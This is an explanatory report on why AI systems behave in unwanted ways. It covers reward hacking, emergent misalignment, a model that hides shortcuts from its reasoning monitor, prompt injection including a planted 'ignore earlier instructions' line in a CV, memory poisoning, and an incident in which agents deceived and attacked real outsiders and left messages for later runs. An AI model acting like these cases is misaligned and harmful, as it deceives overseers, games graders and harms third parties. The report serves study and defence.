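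Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024) that language models can degrade when trained on the output of earlier models. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

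In that experiment, synthetic text replaced most or all of the original text, which developers can avoid. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares replacing the old data with adding to it. It proves that, for a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while keeping every generation's data limits the error to π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value. The paper's experiments with language models were consistent with this. Collapse is therefore more a risk for developers who lose track of which text people wrote than an unavoidable result of using synthetic data.

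Advanced model collapse is obvious in the output, but the early stage is easier to miss because a model can lose rare topics while its average score hardly changes. A developer would detect this loss by comparing each new model with the last on a fixed set of human-written material that includes rare cases.

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, the grader measures something that usually accompanies what the developer wants. For example, a grader for a coding task may check whether a program passes a set of tests. If an attempt passes by cheating, the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour produced it, as it would for an honest solution. This is called *reward hacking*, and it can occur without an attacker or an error in the training algorithm.

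*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training a family of models, describes a typical case. The models had to fix bugs in real software projects, and the grader ran each project's tests. The bugs were old, and people had already published the fixes. Some agents found the published fix and built their answer from it, which passed the tests without showing any skill at fixing bugs. Scores can rise this way while ability stays the same. The developers used a separate agent to look for such leaks, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until it found no more.

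The reward can also come from people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed poor plans and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update and then explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI judged that the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

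Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. That was unsurprising, since the trial measured much the same approval as the faulty reward. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released it. None of the tests used to decide the release measured sycophancy.

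Ordinary testing often misses a bad reward because the developer is likely to use the same measure for training and testing. A separate check can find it. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, looks for cheating in its tests. Højmark and colleagues report that, on one of METR's agent set-ups, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model. The problem may be easing. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

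### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments since 2025 have shown that when a model learns to cheat on coding tests, the damage sometimes extends beyond programming.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the wider effect disappeared, although the code was the same. What the model learned evidently depended on what the examples implied about their writer's character.

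Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer is less likely to notice it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

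Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a fine-tuned model suppressed them. On this account, the model had already learned how villains speak during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it imitate them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of similar patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

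Researchers still dispute the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they have supported rival accounts with different data, models and training methods, so the accounts cannot be compared directly. The misconduct also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things outright. Wang and colleagues found little of the effect when they used real people's errors instead of synthetic ones, except where the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

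In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al.) linked reward hacking to broader misbehaviour. The researchers told a model about some ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and feign good behaviour, none of which it had been trained to do. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

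Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the basic result with a smaller, public set-up. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. The model became more misaligned in the runs where it learned to cheat, but not in the others. In one scenario it could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for a violation.

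Both studies also found a simple remedy that fits the idea of an implied character. If the training prompt states that cheating is acceptable in this case, the model still cheats, but the misconduct mostly doesn't spread. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit, so the remedy may not be dependable. OpenAI's results are also milder. Wang and colleagues examined reward hacking on real coding tasks and saw more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

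Tests reveal a change of this kind only if they cover the situations where it appears. A team that fine-tunes a model to write code will probably test its code, and could miss changes in how it answers other questions. Even 44 general questions, the number Wang and colleagues used, can expose a badly affected model, and training on about 200 good examples was then enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that after standard safety training on chat-style requests, their model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. Betley and colleagues also made a version that was malicious only when a trigger appeared. Like any other model with a backdoor, it would pass tests that don't include the trigger.

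Asking a model about its attitudes does not reliably show how later training will affect it. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment by first training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as harmless. The model then described reward hacking favourably and maintained that view when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

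### Models that learn to please the grader

A model may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning a particular way to cheat. This is called *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developer.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's stated the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

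They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded completion and 24% when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

For their larger set of experiments, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

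Δ = logit(rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it and the grader doesn't)

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. For the promise, the formula gives about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. In 14 coding tests that used harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, Δ also tended to rise during training when the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the choice was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, which suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader rather than to authority in general.

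The documents had to give the two parties conflicting wishes. In early trials that described only one party's wishes, the models inferred that everyone else probably wanted the same thing, so the results did not show which party the models were following.

These were unfinished versions of o3, and the tests covered coding, so the numbers don't apply to the product that OpenAI released. The problem for testing is more general, because adding test cases won't expose a reward-seeking model if it correctly works out what each one rewards. Højmark and colleagues also record models that recognised a test of reward-seeking and chose the users' preference because they expected the grader to reward that. An email assistant that behaved this way would report its own errors for as long as it expected honest reports to earn a good score.

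### A penalty in the wrong place

Developers can also choose a sensible reward and then apply it incorrectly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a case at Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google used a penalty to discourage a model from taking illegitimate shortcuts. In one training run, it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well, so the model could reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts.

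Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

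Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in that run, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning it in the first. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google cites the case as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

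Ordinary testing catches many engineering mistakes, because a mislabelled column or a broken data file usually makes a model visibly worse. This mistake instead made the model's reasoning unreliable as evidence, so a developer who tested the model by reading its reasoning would have concluded that it was improving. Only a check of the solutions themselves could show otherwise.

### Models and datasets from suppliers

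An organisation that starts with someone else's model inherits every cause that arose in the model's development, along with anything an attacker added. OWASP calls it *supply-chain model poisoning* when an attacker manipulates a model before an unsuspecting buyer obtains it. The attacker can poison the supplier's data or alter the weights directly.

In 2023, the French firm Mithril Security demonstrated direct alteration by editing an open model, GPT-J-6B, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It uploaded the edited model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the real maker's. The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so running that benchmark would not have exposed the change. A developer who fine-tuned the model might have passed the false claim on to customers.

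A downloaded model can also contain ordinary malicious software. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run commands as soon as a program opens the file, and OWASP reports that public collections have repeatedly distributed models containing such code. The model's answers may still be good, so testing them may not reveal the code. Whoever downloads the model needs to scan the file before opening it and try it first on an isolated machine.

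Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the supplier published will reveal a change made in transit, but not a backdoor that was there when the supplier computed the fingerprint. The buyer depends on the supplier's records of where the data came from to detect such a backdoor, and those records may be incomplete or false.

Supplied material can be defective even if no one has tampered with it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning project that used some openly available *training environments*, which are packaged tasks with their own graders. One environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the code's version history. The developers had audited the environments before training, but they found many faults only when increasingly capable models started to exploit them. By the end, they had made 305 fixes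 across 114 environment repositories.

The supplier of a hosted model can change it after the buyer has tested it. OWASP lists silent model updates among the risks for buyers to manage. An organisation that approved its email assistant in March may be running a different model under the same name in June, without having tested it.

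## Causes that arise in use and in the running system

A model that works well at the end of development can still behave in unwanted ways once it is in use. Someone may give it a misleading input, a user may make too vague a request, or an engineer may change the software around it. In most of these cases the weights do not change, so someone inspecting the trained model would find nothing wrong.

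### Evasion

Attackers usually use evasion against models that sort inputs into classes, such as malware scanners or face recognisers. The change they make to the input can be too small for a person to notice.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why small changes can have large effects in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its *n* numbers by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker shifts every number by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the average size of a weight is *m*, the score changes by

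ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × *n* × *m*

The change in a linear model's score grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01 and each number shifts by 0.01, each shift changes the score by only 0.0001 on average, but together they change it by about 15. Modern networks are more complicated, but the paper argues that they behave almost linearly over short distances. In its best-known example, an imperceptible change made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

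An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate the best change to an input directly, but other attackers have to experiment. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* estimates that experimenting takes thousands of queries, and that an attacker with full knowledge of the model needs roughly a tenth as many. If the owner allows one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week, which gives the owner time to notice. That delay is no help if the attacker can practise on a similar model, because an input that fools one model often fools another. The attack may then need no trial queries on the target.

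### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits a language model's ability to follow instructions, whereas evasion exploits a model's decision about a piece of data. An attacker can act as the user and type an instruction meant to override the operator's (direct injection), or plant an instruction in material that the model will read (indirect injection).

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV to be data, but the model may treat that line as an instruction.

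Security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. Carelessly written websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into an SQL command, so a visitor could type a piece of SQL and make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

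David C argues that language models have no equivalent place to put the boundary. The system prompt, the user's request and the CV all reach the model as one series of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. An engineer can put marks around the CV and add a warning that it is untrusted, but these are more tokens in the same series. They make the model less likely to follow the planted line, but it still can. Training a model to prioritise the operator's instructions also reduces the risk without removing it. Filters that look for known phrases do worse, because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways.

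He therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully remove prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries can remove SQL injection. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can trick into using its privileges for them. His argument is about how current models process text, so it doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart. For systems built on today's models, he advises organisations to manage the remaining risk, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate that risk.

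Measured success rates support the view that training makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but does not prevent it entirely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The models worked as agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

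Those rates include many failed experiments by people still looking for a method, so a polished attack would probably succeed more often. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives results on a set of strong attacks compiled by the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63.0% of the time. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The lower observed figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was consistently weak against others. Developers have since replaced both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models, so the figures indicate the general pattern rather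 than how the latest products perform.

An attacker can also make many attempts by sending the same email to thousands of people, whose assistants each read it once. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that limits on how often somebody can query a model do not stop an injection that works the first time. Checking who is logged in does not stop it either, because the planted text arrives during a legitimate user's session.

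### Harm from ordinary instructions

An agent can do damage while carrying out a harmless request from its own user, even without any planted text, because people leave most of what they want unstated. For example, a user who asks an agent to free some disk space rarely tells it to keep the family photographs.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such cases in agents that operate a computer through its ordinary programs. In one case, the user wanted a restricted account for logging in to a machine remotely. The agent wrongly took this to require changing the login settings for the whole machine, so it allowed passwords, a weaker method, for everyone. The researchers excluded slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", which they expect more capable agents to stop making.

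Their method starts from a harmless task in OSWorld, a standard set of tests for computer-using agents:

1. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly happen during the task, and rewords the instruction slightly to make the harm more likely.
2. Other models check that the new wording is realistic, has a safe interpretation and doesn't ask for the harm.
3. The agent carries out the instruction, and an automatic judge reviews what it did.
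4. If nothing harmful happened, a model uses the record of that run to reword the instruction again, up to ten times.

The researchers produced 361 starting points from 66 tasks. When GPT-5 did the rewording, they found a harmful wording for 72.5% of the starting points that used only the operating system's own programs with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, and for 81.6% with OpenAI's Operator. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model tested on a smaller sample, reached 85.0%. For tasks that involved several applications, the figures for Haiku, Operator and Opus were 60.8%, 67.8% and 86.7% respectively. The judge rated the harm as high or critical in about 15% of the Opus runs.

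These percentages are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because they measure how often a search for a wording that causes harm succeeds. In 69% to 86% of the successes, the search needed more than one wording. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs. The judge also made mistakes. Three researchers reviewed a sample of the cases it had flagged and confirmed 79.5% of them.

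But a real person could use these wordings, and they don't depend on the quirks of a single model. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed examples to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the examples caused harm at least once. In a typical example, a vague request to tidy up led the agent to delete too much. People usually assume that a helper will preserve data and change no more than the job needs, but the agents did not reliably do so unless the instruction explicitly told them to.

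### An agent that attacked outsiders

In July 2026, an agent went much further beyond its task during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI was measuring how well models could solve a hacking exercise, in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

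UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code publicly, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

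AISI's staff had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but they hadn't told it to leave outsiders alone either. They had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, and learned of the attack from a general alert about unusual network traffic. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had the information they needed.

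Mythos 5 may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, as it had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. During a long task, an agent regularly replaces its full history with a summary short enough to fit into its input. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a second model simulating responses from the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

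After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. It still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions, so a mistaken belief about the maintainer is at best part of the explanation. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

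The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they could not confirm this without access to the details of that training.

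The researchers also built 100 other simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for four other models.

The low rates are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. The newer Anthropic models' reasoning mostly referred to scope or harm. It also mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's reasoning, which did so in only 2% of runs. Some of the high rates are also hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

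Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It agrees with AISI that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so where they agree, each only partly confirms the other.

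A test environment can mislead a model more directly. In a separate review, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude was, according to its instructions, in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An agent that believed those instructions would have had some excuse, whereas Mythos 5 in the AISI replays had a summary with the opposite information. OpenAI's agents also attacked an outside organisation during a test that July, breaking into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

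### Changed instructions

Unwanted behaviour can also arise from the running system, without a hostile input or an ambitious agent. The simplest cause is an edit to the system prompt, which can change a model's behaviour for all users at once.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X, including questions about baseball and a photograph, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's normal review. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers at all hours.

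The model itself had not changed, and removing the edit ended the behaviour. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks over about 16 hours. xAI again attributed the behaviour to a cause outside the model, saying that an update to the surrounding code had brought old instructions back into use.

Grok's replies in May were so far off topic that users noticed within hours. A mistyped address in an email assistant's prompt would be much harder to notice, but a record of edits would show the change. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording updates to prompts and model versions alongside the model's inputs and outputs. An investigator can then compare the date of the first bad output with the date of the last change.

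### Corrupted memory and documents

A product's document store and its memory of earlier sessions let new information reach the model without retraining. An attacker can also leave text in either one that will affect later answers.

An attacker may need to plant only a few texts to control the answers of a system that draws on a collection of documents. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that five planted texts per question, in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection gives little protection because the search step gives the model only the few texts that best match the question, and the attacker writes the planted texts to match.

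A prompt injection normally affects only one conversation, because the next starts with a fresh input, but long-term memory can carry it into later ones. In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT's Mac application store an instruction in its long-term memory. The instruction then entered every later conversation and made ChatGPT send the conversation's contents to the attacker. A user would have had no reason to connect a conversation with a web page they had closed weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the route used to send out the data.

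An agent can also create a memory that nobody designed. During the AISI test, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents, working on the same exercise in separate runs, found and used them. Wiping each agent's own memory between runs would not have removed those messages.

Memory can also go wrong by accident. Suppose the user tells the email assistant never to write to a former business partner. Some weeks later, the assistant condenses its notes and leaves out the restriction. The next time the partner's name comes up, the assistant writes to him. The only evidence is the missing sentence, which an investigator will find only if somebody kept the earlier version of the notes.

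### Altered weights

An attacker who breaks into the server can replace or edit the model file, with the same results as tampering before release. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the original will reveal the change.

Weights can also change in the computer's memory while the file on disk stays intact. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that a program sharing a graphics processor with a model could flip individual bits by disturbing the electrical charge in nearby memory cells. One flipped bit reduced the accuracy of an image classifier from about 80% to less than 1%.

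The damage is so great because of how computers store the numbers. A common 16-bit format uses five bits for an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest of those bits from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The enormous value then far outweighs everything the network adds it to. A stray particle or a failing chip could flip the same bit by chance. Memory with error correction repairs most single flips, and reloading the model from disk restores the original weights. A model that fails this badly is easy to spot, but a flip in a less important bit might make only some answers slightly worse.

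### Serving faults

*Serving* means running a model on computers that answer users' requests. The weights determine a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. It also assigns each request to a machine. Mistakes in either job can make a good model produce bad output.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains how three such mistakes affected Claude at the same time. The company runs its models on several kinds of hardware, and each mistake affected only part of the traffic.

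From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that accepted much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

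On 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of server began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English received replies with stray Thai or Chinese characters, and others received code with obvious errors.

The third fault came from an improvement to the code that picks the next token. That code uses a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The change exposed a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code for the hardware) that sometimes made the method discard the most probable token. This depended on details such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

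In the older terms of dependability engineering, the compiler bug was a dormant fault that the new code activated. Anthropic's tests had not caught the problems. The company said that Claude's scores hardly moved because it often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The three problems also overlapped, which made diagnosis harder because users reported different symptoms at different rates, with no single apparent cause. Fixing all three took until September.

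### Unannounced updates

When a supplier updates a hosted model without telling customers, the new version may be better on average and still break a product that relied on a particular behaviour of the old one.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 50 programming problems, with instructions to return only code. The share of answers that ran unedited fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. This does not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but a product that ran the model's answers directly would have stopped working even though its owner had changed nothing.

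The buyer of a hosted model can't compare fingerprints, because the supplier keeps the weights. The buyer can only send the same test requests at intervals and look for changes in the answers. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to alter. These protect buyers from planned updates but not from serving faults, which affected dated versions of Claude as much as other versions.

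### Drift

Drift can occur without any change to the system. In statistical terms, a model learns from examples of inputs *x* and correct answers *y*, which occur together with probability

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

Either P(*x*) or P(*y* | *x*) can change after training. If P(*x*) changes, the model receives kinds of input that were rare in its training examples. If P(*y* | *x*) changes, the right answer to a familiar input is no longer the one the model learned. For a spam filter, P(*x*) changes when users start to write in another language, and P(*y* | *x*) changes when a phrase that only spammers used becomes common in legitimate mail.

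*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a model that the University of Michigan's hospital used to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In April 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. The model itself had not changed, but it began to raise so many false alarms that the hospital switched it off.

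Slow drift, as opposed to abrupt change like the pandemic, seems to be common. *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela et al., 2022) reports on four standard types of model trained on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. Accuracy declined over time in 91% of the model-dataset combinations. These were small predictive models, so the percentage may not carry over to language models, which can look up recent information. But a language model may still rely on what it learned before its training cut-off when nothing in its input contradicts it.

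Drift can lead to the same leak as an attack. Suppose the email assistant has correctly sent contracts to an outside law firm for two years. The firm then changes its name and lets its old domain lapse, and a stranger registers it. The next contract goes to the stranger. An engineer who compared the assistant's weights, prompt and memory with their earlier versions would find no changes.

Drift often goes unnoticed because the correct answer becomes known late or never. A bank learns whether a loan was a good decision only when the borrower repays or defaults. Until then, it can compare recent inputs with the training data. This may reveal a change in P(*x*), but it can miss a change in P(*y* | *x*) because the inputs may look the same.

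### The causes compared

Several of the signs in the table's last column can be seen only if somebody records the model's inputs, outputs and actions.

| Cause | Who or what can trigger it | Whether it persists after the session | Sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Anyone who can supply an input | No, but the same input will often work again | An odd input or a long series of similar ones; sometimes nothing |
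| Prompt injection | The user, or anyone whose text the model reads | No, unless it reaches the memory or the model reads the text again | Planted text in the recorded input, and an action the user did not request |
| Ordinary instructions | Any user, without meaning to | The behaviour ends, but deleted files or changed settings remain | A recorded action that goes beyond the request |
| Changed system prompt | An administrator, or an intruder with the same access | Yes, for every user, until somebody reverses it | An entry in the change record, and a sudden shift across users |
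| Corrupted memory or documents | Anyone who can write to the store, including the agent | Yes, until somebody corrects the store | A false or missing entry, and bad answers that draw on the same text |
| Altered weights | An intruder on the server, or a hardware fault | Yes, until somebody reloads a clean copy | A changed fingerprint if the file was altered; none if only the working memory was |
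| Serving fault | The provider's engineers | Yes, until they fix it, though it may affect only some requests | Scattered complaints, and different results from different servers |
| Unannounced update | The supplier | Yes | Changed answers to a fixed set of test requests |
| Drift | Changes in the world | Yes, and it may grow | Falling accuracy once the correct answers are known |

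## How limiting harm differs from preventing an event

Each cause of unwanted behaviour needs its own preventive measures, but an organisation can also lower its risk by limiting the damage an unwanted request can do. Safety engineers use a standard diagram to show the two approaches, and economists have a theory of how to divide money between them.

### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event, the *top event*, in the middle. Lines run into it from possible causes on the left and fan out to possible consequences on the right. Preventive controls sit between the causes and the event, and limiting controls sit between the event and the consequences.

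*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) includes a bow-tie diagram for the gates that release water from a dam. The top event is the loss of control over the gates. Causes of that loss include false sensor readings, a failed hydraulic pump and a wrongly configured controller, and the preventive controls include spare sensors and checks on configuration changes. One consequence is downstream flooding, and the controls that limit harm include a manual override, an emergency closing mechanism and flood warnings.

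An attack on a Norwegian dam shows both sides of the diagram. In April 2025, hackers opened the gates of the dam, in Bremanger, through an internet-connected control panel with a weak password. About 7.2 million litres of water escaped over four hours before the operators noticed and regained control. The password failed as a preventive control, and the operators were slow to respond. Nobody was hurt, largely because the river was far below flood level.

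For the email assistant, the top event is the model's request to send private mail to an outsider. On the left, one line runs from poisoned training text through checks on data sources, another from a planted instruction through training the model to resist such instructions, and a third from a mistyped address through a colleague's review of prompt changes. The lines on the right lead to consequences such as a stranger reading a newsletter, reading a medical file or using a password-reset link to take over an account. A rule that the email tool sends only to approved addresses sits just to the right of the event, before the lines separate. A rule that hides password-reset messages from the assistant affects only the account takeover.

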